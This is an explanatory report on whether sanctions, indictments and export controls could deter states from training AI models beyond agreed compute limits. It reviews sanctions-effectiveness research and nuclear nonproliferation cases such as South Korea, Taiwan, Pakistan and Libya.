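# Would sanctions, indictments and export controls deter unregulated AI training in uncooperative states?

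## What is unregulated AI training abroad, and what can other states do about it?

Unregulated AI training means training a large AI model outside the rules that other states have agreed or imposed. The host state may have no rules, ignore its own, or reject those that other states favour. Foreign governments cannot send police into its data centres, but they can withhold goods, freeze assets, charge people with crimes and close their markets. They have used such measures for decades against nuclear programmes, hackers and bank secrecy. Nobody has yet used them to enforce an agreed cap on AI training, because no such cap exists.

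### What a large run takes

A model learns during training, when software feeds it text in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

The Swiss model Apertus is a good worked example because its developers published the details. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) estimates 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and says such a run realistically takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips. It estimates that the chips use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an average of a little over 2 megawatts.

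The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 75 times as much as Apertus, and newer models may well have passed it. At Apertus's speed per chip, a run that size would take about 300,000 chips for 90 days, or 100,000 chips for nine months. The highest power draw of any AI supercomputer rose from 13 megawatts in 2019 to an estimated 300 in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

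Many training runs now last more than 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that the developer would do better to start later with newer ones. A government that cannot buy better chips might not care about this limit, and could make up for its limited hardware by training for longer.

Training is also expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), citing Epoch AI's modelling, reports that the hardware and energy cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend holds. Chips account for half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff for a quarter to half.

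Outsiders can withhold chips more easily than the other inputs because chips, unlike electricity and text, depend on a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

### Why proposed rules count FLOP

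A regulator can estimate a training run's FLOP in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, but nobody can test how dangerous a model is before it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for thresholds largely because compute can be counted early enough for a regulator to step in. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, and a high threshold exempts almost everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard and expects only a few companies to train at the frontier, once or twice a year each.

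A fixed threshold becomes less selective over time, though, as more models exceed it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

The threshold also misses more as time passes. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than Apertus took. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), or use less compute in training and more when the model answers questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both among the ways developers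 can gain capability without crossing a training threshold. A government that wanted to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering its limit, and each cut would bring more actors and smaller buildings within its scope.

### The law in December 2026

No treaty caps AI training, and none seems close. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but no written statement includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is Washington's current term for AI). At a summit that same week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, sees little hope for now of a binding US-China treaty on the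 pace of AI.

The closest thing to a joint response is a declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in November. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, but they set no limit on training.

Domestic law goes further, but only within its own territory. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk" and adds duties such as testing and incident reporting. It does not forbid the training, and it does not cover a developer that keeps its model and the model's output out of Europe. Britain has only an emerging, non-statutory code. *Beyond Training*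 (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that they all attach duties to training compute and none to inference, which is the running of a finished model.

The United States mainly tries to limit the supply of computing power. Since October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, though it licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a November 2026 rule formally dropped a planned worldwide licensing scheme, kept BIS's claim to control many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and extended licensing to data centres abroad that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also removed a control on model weights, the trained parameters of a model.

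Whether AI training counts as "unregulated" depends on whose rules are applied. Since 2023, China has had rules under which companies that offer generative AI to the public may have to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the regulator. A Chinese training run could therefore be lawful in China even if it went against everything the United States wanted. The United States could also become the uncooperative state, if other countries agreed on a cap and it held to Trump's position. In that case, the uncooperative state would control most of the strongest enforcement tools.

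### Whose decision it is

A threat can only work on someone able to do what it demands. In the simplest case, this is a government that runs the AI project itself. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe an American version, in which a national project races to build advanced AI to control its development worldwide. They think this would be unacceptably dangerous. A government with that aim weighs national power against the penalty. It can shield its engineers from foreign courts and pass much of the economic loss on to its population.

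A government may instead tolerate a private project, perhaps because it wants the investment or sees no harm in it. Other states can then press both the company and the government. The company has investors, suppliers, bank accounts and staff who want to travel. The government may value its other trade more than one firm's data centre.

The government of a weak state might oppose the project but be unable to stop it, because it has no inspectors, does not control the territory or cannot trust its own officials. Punishing such a government does not make it more able to comply. Helping it with policing, or cutting the supply of chips, makes more sense. This case seems unlikely at today's frontier, because it is hard to arrange 100 megawatts of reliable power without the authorities knowing, but a run that draws 2 megawatts would be easier to hide.

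### The tools

| Tool | What a government does | Whom it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Restricts trade, finance, assets or travel to change a target's conduct, punish it or limit what it can do | The target, and everyone under the sanctioning state's law who deals with it |
| Secondary sanctions | Penalises third parties for dealing with a sanctioned target | Foreign banks, shippers and suppliers, who must choose between the target and the sanctioning state |
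| Export controls | Requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses | Sellers and resellers, and through them the buyer |
| Entity List | Names foreign parties that may not receive US-controlled items without a Commerce Department licence | The listed party and its suppliers, including suppliers outside the United States |
| Indictment | Formally charges a person or company with a crime | The accused, chiefly if they travel or hold assets within reach |
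| Exclusion from a market | Bars a product or company from sale on its territory | Developers who want customers there |

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that export control lists describe items by technical specification. "Catch-all" provisions add unlisted items if they are intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Software and information already in the public domain are generally exempt, so the controls don't cover most basic AI algorithms. Data and models also cross borders over networks, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect. Chips are much the easiest part of AI to control because they are physical objects made in few factories.

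A state can both indict and sanction the same person. To indict, a prosecutor needs evidence that would persuade a court, and the trial usually can't begin until the accused is arrested. A government can impose sanctions by executive decision, on a lower standard of proof. Excluding a developer from a market does not hurt it if it wants the model for its own army or its home customers.

### Deterrence, coercion, denial and disruption

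Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. Coercion makes an actor stop or reverse something already under way. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this "compellence" and thought it generally harder than deterrence, because the actor has already spent the money and would have to back down in public. Denial withholds what the act requires, making it harder or impossible even if the actor still wants to do it. Disruption interrupts the activity, for instance by seizing equipment or shutting off rented servers, but the actor may start again.

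One measure can serve several of these purposes. If the US Commerce Department puts a company on the Entity List, it denies that company chips and may deter a second company that fears the same treatment. Deterrence is harder to prove than denial because it requires evidence that someone changed their mind, not just that the chips did not arrive.

The basic condition for deterrence comes from the economics of crime, where Gary Becker gave it its modern form in 1968:

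p × C > G

Here p is the probability of punishment as the actor judges it, C is the actor's loss if punished, and G is the gain from going ahead. If the actor expects a one in ten chance of punishment, the loss has to exceed ten times the gain to deter it. Other states must detect the run, establish who is behind it and agree to act, so p is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If each step has an even chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, p is one in eight.

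The cost, C, includes only additional cost. A country already under heavy sanctions has less left to lose, and a penalty it will face whatever it does has no deterrent effect. The gain, G, is the difficult term for AI, because a government that expects advanced models to decide the balance of power may value the gain above any trade penalty that others are willing to impose.

Timing also matters, because an actor penalised after a training run still has the model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for violations to be detected before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Once a 100-day run has begun, other states have little time to coerce the actor, but they get more notice if a large data centre has to be built first.

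### Why the effects are hard to measure

Successful deterrence leaves no event to count. Most states have never trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but most could not have afforded to, so their not doing so isn't evidence of deterrence. The cases that make the news overrepresent failures, because by the time sanctions are in force, the threat of them has usually failed.

Sanctions would also be just one of several things affecting how many large models are trained. Epoch AI's projections for the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 range from 61 to 528, with a median of 235, depending on investment and on how many developers keep up with the leaders. If governments imposed sanctions tomorrow and the 2030 count came to 150, nobody could tell from the count alone whether sanctions or lower investment had kept it below the median.

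The most troublesome possibility is displacement, where enforcement moves an activity to another place, actor or method without reducing the total, which can look like success from outside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a ban on large runs to drive violators into covert training spread over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Wasil and colleagues list other ways to hide, including underground halls, shell companies and data centres inside power plants.

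Even without a ban, outsiders have incomplete knowledge of where the world's AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only, and located the facilities that house 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They add that satellite images reliably reveal sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The Apertus training run would have fit in a site well below that size.

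Finding a data center also doesn't reveal what happens inside it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. A forbidden run of that size would use about 4% of the site's monthly capacity.

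## How often do sanctions change what a government does?

The most often quoted estimate is that sanctions succeed in one case in three. It comes from a catalogue of cases that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled and kept enlarging. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, they credited sanctions with success in 40 of 115 episodes between 1914 and 1990. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007) extended the analysis to 174 episodes. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer gives the same success rate for 224 episodes and admits that he and his co-authors apply "tolerant standards".

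Other researchers' estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from 4% to 56%. The estimates differ mostly because researchers define a case and a success differently, and only a little because they disagree about what happened.

### Forty successes or five

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reexamined the 40 successes and accepted five of them, or 4% of the 115 episodes. According to the Wilson Quarterly, he rejected most of the others because he thought that direct or indirect force had settled 18 cases, that the target had never made the demanded concession in eight, and that six were trade disputes.

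The 18 force cases make up about half of the cases Pape removed, and Kuwait shows why such cases are hard to score. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the United States and its allies imposed sweeping sanctions and then went to war. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, recall that economists tended to expect the sanctions to force a withdrawal within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. The war began before either prediction could be tested. A researcher looking for any contribution could still credit the sanctions with weakening Iraq, but Pape's rule attributes the outcome to military force.

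Elliott objected that the original study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape (1998), in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, stood by his count. The two were answering different questions. A government that has ruled out force needs to know how often sanctions succeed without it, and Pape's count comes closer to measuring that. But his 4% is probably too low, because it treats all 18 cases involving force as failures, and in some of them sanctions may never have had the chance to succeed alone. Counting all 18 as successes would raise the rate to 20%. The eight cases without a concession are harder to dismiss, because the two sides disagree about the historical record.

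### Larger datasets, wider ranges

The TIES dataset, described in Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi's *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (2014), covers 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions. Its coders could determine the outcome of 1,024 of them. The target gave in, fully or partly, in 384 cases, which is 27% of all cases and 37.5% of those with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements also count as successes, the total rises to 576, or 41% of all cases and 56% of those with a known outcome, but the sender normally gives something up in a settlement too.

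So a single dataset yields anything from 27% to 56%, depending on two choices that the headline figure doesn't show. Nearly half of the cases (672) are also pure trade disputes, which Pape excluded. And one diplomatic campaign can add dozens of cases. Of the 186 cases in TIES from 2000 to 2005 that were not about trade, 71 were American threats against states that had joined the International Criminal Court. The United States wanted those states to sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution.

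The newest large collection is the Global Sanctions Database, which Felbermayr and colleagues use. It covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and classifies their outcomes from public documents and the sender's own announcements. In 455 cases, the sender cited human rights as an aim. About 40% of these sanctions are still in place, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure. About two-thirds of those that have ended were therefore at least partly successful. That is higher than any rate in TIES, but it relies on the senders' assessments of their own sanctions. A government that wants to drop sanctions that have achieved little has a strong incentive to claim success, and Felbermayr and colleagues warn that its aims may have changed since it imposed them.

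*The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) compared sanctions from 1993 to 2022, taken from an earlier release of the same database, with outside measures of conditions in the target country rather than relying on the sender's account. The results on human rights were very different. Countries under human rights sanctions scored 0.06 lower on a civil liberties index that runs from 0 to 1, after adjusting for population and for fixed differences between countries and years.

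They claim in their abstract that sanctions significantly deter war and terrorism, but their regressions do not show this. Sanctions meant to end wars are associated with more conflict deaths, and those against terrorism have no significant association with fewer deaths. In the results section, they conclude that sanctions are not associated with better behaviour. This does not prove that sanctions backfire, since governments tend to sanction countries where things are already going badly.

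Some of the measures of success also poorly match the sanctions' aims. For sanctions meant to change a specific policy, Djankov and Su use a World Bank index of regulatory quality, which would hardly change if a country cancelled a missile test or an AI training run. For sanctions meant to destabilise a regime, they use an index of political stability. They find that sanctioned countries score lower by a quarter of the scale, and they count this as failure even though the senders wanted instability.

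| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 episodes, 1914–1990 | Sanctions contributed to the outcome | About a third |
| Pape | The same 115 | The target conceded, force did not settle the matter, and the dispute was not about trade | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | The target gave in fully or partly | 27% of all cases, 37.5% of those with a known ending |
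| Morgan and colleagues, with settlements | The same 1,412 | The target gave in or the two sides settled | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with a known ending |
| Felbermayr and colleagues, human rights only | 455 cases, 1950–2023 | The sender's public record indicates total or partial success | About 40% of all cases, two-thirds of those that have ended |

### Counting the threats

Governments that would give in to sanctions often give in when threatened with them, so counting only imposed sanctions makes the policy look less effective than it is, a problem known as the selection effect.

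Suppose a country threatens 100 governments with sanctions and 40 of them give in. It sanctions the other 60, and 15 of those give in. Anyone who studies only the imposed sanctions sees 15 successes in 60 cases, or 25%. But threats and sanctions together succeeded in 55 of 100 cases, or 55%.

The selection effect also appears in real data, but it is much smaller than in this example. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) covers 625 threats in TIES for which full information was available. Targets gave in to 134 of them (21%). Senders dropped 206 of the failed threats and carried out the other 285, after which 93 of the sanctioned targets (33%) gave in. Overall, 227 of the 625 threats (36%) led to full or partial compliance. Counting threats as well as imposed sanctions therefore raises the success rate by less than four percentage points, compared with 30 in the example.

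The difference comes mostly from bluffing. In the example, the sender imposes sanctions whenever a threat fails, while real senders abandon a third of all their threats. Without those abandoned threats, the success rate would be 54%, almost the same as in the example. They still belong in the count, because a target that hears a threat doesn't know whether the sender means it.

Felbermayr and colleagues think governments keep imposing sanctions that fail largely because others would soon stop believing their threats if they never carried them out. Their example is the sanctions on Russia after 2022. Almost all scholars expected that these would not get Russia out of Ukraine, but most supported them anyway. The sanctions made the invasion more damaging to Russia and might deter the next government that considers an invasion.

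No dataset measures that last effect. Many American laws threaten sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism, tests a nuclear device or does something similar. Morgan and colleagues open a case under such a law only when a country breaks it, because counting every law-abiding country as a success would vastly overstate the power of threats. The rule is sensible, but it leaves out every government that wanted to break the law and was deterred. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would also be a standing threat against every country, and the published rates don't measure how many countries such a threat deters.

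### Which conditions hold up

Researchers have proposed many factors that make sanctions work, but the evidence for most of them is weak. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury, 1998) reanalysed the Hufbauer data and found that most of the relationships behind the original policy recommendations were statistically insignificant.

In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tested 18 factors from the literature more systematically. They ran a regression for each possible combination of the factors, 262,143 in all, on the TIES cases from 1971 to 2000. A factor that matters only when certain others are included will show an effect in some of these regressions but not in others.

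Two factors were consistently associated with success. Both threatened and imposed sanctions worked more often when their expected or actual cost to the target was high, and when the senders acted through an international institution. Seven other factors had effects in a fairly consistent direction, but were statistically significant in only about half of the models that covered both threats and imposed sanctions. The remaining nine had no systematic effect.

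One of those nine was the number of senders, which is a little surprising. Morgan and colleagues found that 51% of sanctions by several states succeeded, compared with 31% of those by a single state. Perhaps the institution matters more than the number of senders, because it can coordinate its members and notice when one of them keeps trading with the target. Institutions may also act mostly against isolated countries, which would have been easier targets anyway, and the regressions can't distinguish between these explanations.

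Felbermayr and colleagues report that the success of sanctions depends on how much the sender demands. Sanctions over human rights succeed more often than those meant to change a regime or settle a territorial dispute, and it is easier to prevent a war with sanctions than to end one. It may take a much larger penalty to change a government's defence policy than to change a customs rule.

Studies conflict on whether threats of sanctions work better or worse when the demand is large. Bapat and colleagues found that threats over weighty issues succeeded more often than others, while Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats over military action, territory and weapons supply succeeded less often. The two studies overlap in authors and data, but Bapat and colleagues also treat human rights and political influence as weighty issues, and count settlements as successes. Morgan and Kobayashi's narrower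 definition is more relevant here because training limits would be a security demand. Morgan and Kobayashi also found that threats did better when the sender spelled out what the target had to change, and a limit in FLOP would at least be clear.

The evidence doesn't consistently support the common claim that sanctions work better on friends than on enemies. Bapat and colleagues found no systematic effect of either alliance or rivalry across all their models. Earlier studies disagreed about whether alliances help, hurt, or make no difference. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* makes the claim, and there is a good reason to believe it. A government that expects more quarrels with the sender has to worry that one concession will invite the next demand.

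The evidence on targeted sanctions, which hit particular people, firms or sectors, is no tidier:

- CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the success rate of most targeted sanctions at about 20%, against 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions.
- Felbermayr and colleagues cite research in which targeted sanctions usually do better than broad ones, but also research in which a complete trade ban does better than a partial one.
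- Bapat and colleagues found no systematic effect either way.

Part of the problem is that sources define "targeted" very differently. CNAS, an American think tank, includes bans on luxury goods and restrictions on whole sectors. Bapat and colleagues mean sanctions aimed at a country's leaders, its business interests or its military. A ban on advanced chips would be targeted in that it leaves most trade alone, but it could affect a country's AI developers very broadly. The finding about severe costs is probably the better guide to such a ban.

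### How targets adjust

Even severe economic harm from sanctions may not last. Djankov and Su survey several studies of how firms respond to sanctions, and the firms generally find a way around them quickly. After sanctions hit Iran in 2008, its exporters redirected two-thirds of their non-oil exports to countries that had not imposed sanctions, and total exports rose. German financial sanctions against 20 countries caused direct flows to collapse, but Germany's flows with those countries' main trading partners outside the EU soon increased, which suggests that the money was moving through those partners instead. After sanctions on Iran and Russia, the sanctioning countries' own exports fell but recovered significantly within two years, as firms that knew the market shipped through neighbouring countries.

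Russian oil is the best-known recent example. China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023, according to figures that Felbermayr and colleagues quote. They also report a 2024 estimate that Russia's closer trade with China, India and Turkey may have outweighed its losses from the sanctions. Countries can also replace imports with domestic production. Trade sanctions raised Iran's output in some branches of agriculture by up to 30%.

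A threat of sanctions gives the target time to prepare. One study in Djankov and Su's survey found that trade between two countries rises after one threatens the other with sanctions, because firms stock up. For durable goods such as chips, a long public warning could therefore weaken the threat by giving the target time to stockpile.

The evidence is less clear on whether the damage to the whole economy fades. Djankov and Su cite one study in which sanctions by many countries cut annual growth per head by more than two percentage points, with effects lasting ten years and totalling a quarter of GDP. Another study they cite, covering more than a thousand cases, finds an immediate loss of 0.39% of GDP per head and no long-run effect. These estimates are too far apart for both to describe the typical case. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude from their review that the direct effects on targets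 are large and often long-lasting, though trade with third countries can offset much of this. They add that analysts who ignore the effects on third countries can misjudge the direct effect of trade sanctions by more than half.

Morgan and Kobayashi think adjustment explains why their own theory failed. They tested the standard account, in which the sender and the target bargain, each considering what the other stands to gain or lose. In that account, a threat should work better when the issue matters more to the sender, because the target will expect the sender to carry it out. They found that threats worked less well when the issue mattered more to the sender, and they found little support for the account's other predictions.

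Their explanation is that governments cut trade by passing laws that tell firms to stop trading. The firms then look for new customers, change their business, close down, or break the law. By then, the target has already borne most of the cost. Lifting the sanctions won't revive a bankrupt exporter, and a firm that has signed contracts elsewhere may not want its old customers back. The target gains little by giving in at this stage, so both governments keep making statements that the other ignores. This explanation is a guess they didn't test, but it fits the results and would account for an earlier finding that targets that give in tend to do so within months.

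This evidence mostly concerns goods like oil, which many countries want to buy and many can sell. A target will find it harder to replace something that only a few firms make. But Drury found that countries trying to undermine sanctions succeeded only where the target had originally depended on the sender for its imports. Most states depend on a few foreign companies for advanced AI chips, so third countries could do a lot to undermine sanctions on them.

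### From an average to one future case

Suppose that some states agreed to cap training runs, and another state announced a run above the cap. Sanctions would probably have less than a one-in-three chance of stopping it. A third is a reasonable starting estimate for someone who knows nothing else about the dispute, but anyone judging a real case would know a good deal more, and most of it would suggest a lower chance.

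A demand to stop unregulated AI training would concern security, and the target might well be a rival that valued the model highly. Felbermayr and colleagues see very good evidence that sanctions, however costly, seldom make a state stop a military operation it has begun, especially if the government is authoritarian. A government that believed its security depended on an AI model could view training it in much the same way, even though training a model is not an invasion.

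The estimate might be higher if the main chip-producing countries acted together through an institution, because they would then meet both conditions that Bapat and colleagues found to be robust. Nobody can say how much higher, because past targets differed from this one in so many other respects. The average covers only disputes in which some government thought a threat was worth making, whereas a treaty would oblige its members to act in cases they would otherwise have left alone.

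A case also gets the same score in TIES whether the target gives in after a month or after five years. About half of the cases with a known end date ended within a year, and the mean duration was 2.4 years. A government could finish a 100-day training run and then agree to do no more training, and the sanctions would still count as a success.

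## Have sanctions stopped secret nuclear programmes?

Sanctions have seldom stopped a government that was already working on a nuclear weapon, but the threat of them has probably kept others from starting. Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who looked for governments that considered the likely penalty and held back. General counts of sanctions leave these cases out.

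Nuclear weapons programmes are the nearest precedent for unregulated AI training. In both cases, a government needs scarce equipment, often from abroad, can hide much of the work, and may think its survival depends on the result. There is also a clear rule against nuclear weapons, because most states have promised not to build them under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects those states' nuclear sites.

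### The countries that never started

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so between then and 2014, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile. At the earlier rate, about 18 more would have started. The sanctions that the United States imposed on existing programmes mostly failed, so sanctions don't at first seem to explain the decline.

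*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions have done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting full inspection. Both technologies can make bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Before these laws, a friendly government could hope that the United States would ignore its acquisition of this technology.

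The laws made punishment more likely for every country, but the loss was large only for countries that depended on the United States. Those countries did not pursue secret nuclear programmes, and the ones that did were mostly isolated regimes with little American trade or aid to lose. Sanctions were then imposed on the governments least likely to respond to them, which is why the sanctions actually imposed have such a poor record.

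Miller measured dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. If he is right, dependence should have made countries less likely to start a nuclear programme after the mid-1970s, but not before, when the threat of sanctions was weak. He found support for this in a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. The before-and-after comparison is the best feature of the design. Countries close to the United States may differ from others in many ways, but most of those differences already existed in 1960, so they are unlikely to explain a change after the mid-1970s.

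He also assembled a dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, which he developed further in his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book, reports that sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases where a programme had already begun. That 14% success rate is well below the usual estimate of one in three for sanctions in general.

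Sanctions, or the threat of them, can stop an existing nuclear programme only if the target miscalculated. It may have started before the threat was credible, as South Korea and Taiwan did, or expected American penalties and then faced much broader ones, as Iraq and Iran did. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller likewise concluded that a credible threat can halt an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

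The main difficulty with the argument is that other measures against proliferation began at almost the same time as the American laws. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, points out that Miller accounts for whether each country had joined the NPT, but not for any effect the treaty had on all countries once it existed. A variable for the years after 1970 would overlap so heavily with Miller's variable for the years after 1976 that a statistical analysis could hardly separate their effects. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, credits the Soviet Union, which held back its own allies while the United States held back the others.

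These explanations account for a general decline in new programmes, but they explain less well why dependence on the United States began to matter when it did. Miller's account of which countries were deterred therefore seems sounder than any estimate of how many were. However, only about twenty countries have ever started a programme, so reclassifying a few of them could change the results.

### South Korea and Taiwan

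South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States demanded that he cancel the purchase, and American officials warned that it would endanger the whole security relationship and loans for South Korea's next power reactor. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976.

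Economic pressure alone probably did not achieve this. Park wanted the bomb because he feared losing American protection, and the United States threatened to withdraw that protection if he built it. South Korean interest in a weapon revived after President Jimmy Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw American ground troops, a plan he later shelved. Some research also continued after the programme ended. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

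Taiwan began its nuclear programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 1976 and 1977, after inspectors found irregularities, the United States demanded that Taiwan stop work on reprocessing. Taiwan's government agreed, but its scientists secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been working for the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut its research reactor and dismantle the reprocessing work, and Taiwan complied within months.

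The United States had great leverage over Taiwan because it supplied most of the island's weapons and the fuel for its nuclear power stations, which generated about half its electricity in the mid-1980s. A formal security guarantee explains less of the outcome in Taiwan than in South Korea, because the American defence treaty with Taiwan had ended in 1980.

Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, objects that Miller tends to infer whether a threat was credible from whether the target complied. Taiwan's leaders may have believed the early threats but continued because they feared that the United States would abandon them whatever they did, or because they expected to keep the work hidden. The second possibility fits what happened in 1988. The United States now had a witness from inside the programme, and a threat not much larger than the earlier ones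 ended it.

Taiwan's power stations also complicate the common assumption that civilian nuclear technology helps weapons to spread. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire the bomb. Miller's later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that an energy programme also makes hidden weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more expensive. Both effects could be real, because a country that quarrels with its supplier keeps its trained engineers but still needs fuel for its reactors.

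### Pakistan

In 1971 Pakistan lost a war and, with Bangladesh's independence, more than half its population. Its new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided weeks later to seek a bomb, and India's nuclear test in 1974 strengthened the case for one. The United States wanted Pakistan to give up a French reprocessing plant and pressed France, which withdrew from the contract in 1978. Once the United States learned of Pakistan's enrichment works, it wanted those given up too, and it cut off most aid over them in 1979.

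That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for the Afghan resistance. Congress waived the sanctions in 1981 and approved $3.2 billion in aid over six years. The aid continued even though Pakistan kept working on a bomb and American officials kept asking it to stop. By the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990, the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could build a weapon. Pakistan tested several in 1998 and came under new sanctions, most of which the United States lifted in 2001 when it again wanted help in Afghanistan.

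Miller accepts that the waivers happened but attributes them to the demands of the war rather than to any lack of commitment to stopping the bomb. Jayita Sarkar, the fourth reviewer, thinks this concedes too much. She argues that if security interests can always override the policy, then in practice it was applied case by case. She also cites the fuel that Carter allowed to go to India despite a 1978 law.

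Sarkar's argument is stronger on deterrence. A government deciding whether to build a bomb cares whether the penalty will be imposed, and the reason it might not be makes no difference to that decision. Pakistan depended heavily on American money in the 1980s, so Miller's variable alone would predict restraint, but Pakistan also had good reason to think the United States depended on it.

Aid failed as an inducement for a similar reason. Coe says Pakistan expected to receive the aid whether or not it stopped its nuclear programme, so the episode is not a test of whether a genuinely conditional offer would have worked. He sees no theoretical reason why inducements should do worse than sanctions if they are equally credible and large enough.

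### Libya and North Korea

Supporters of sanctions and supporters of force both claim Libya as a success. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992, but its demands concerned the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and it suspended the sanctions in 1999 after Libya handed over two suspects for trial. The United States kept its own, older sanctions, which barred American companies and equipment from Libya's ageing oil industry. In secret talks, American officials told Libya that these would stay until it dealt with its unconventional weapons.

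Libyan officials approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Qaddafi gave up the country's nuclear programme. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year.

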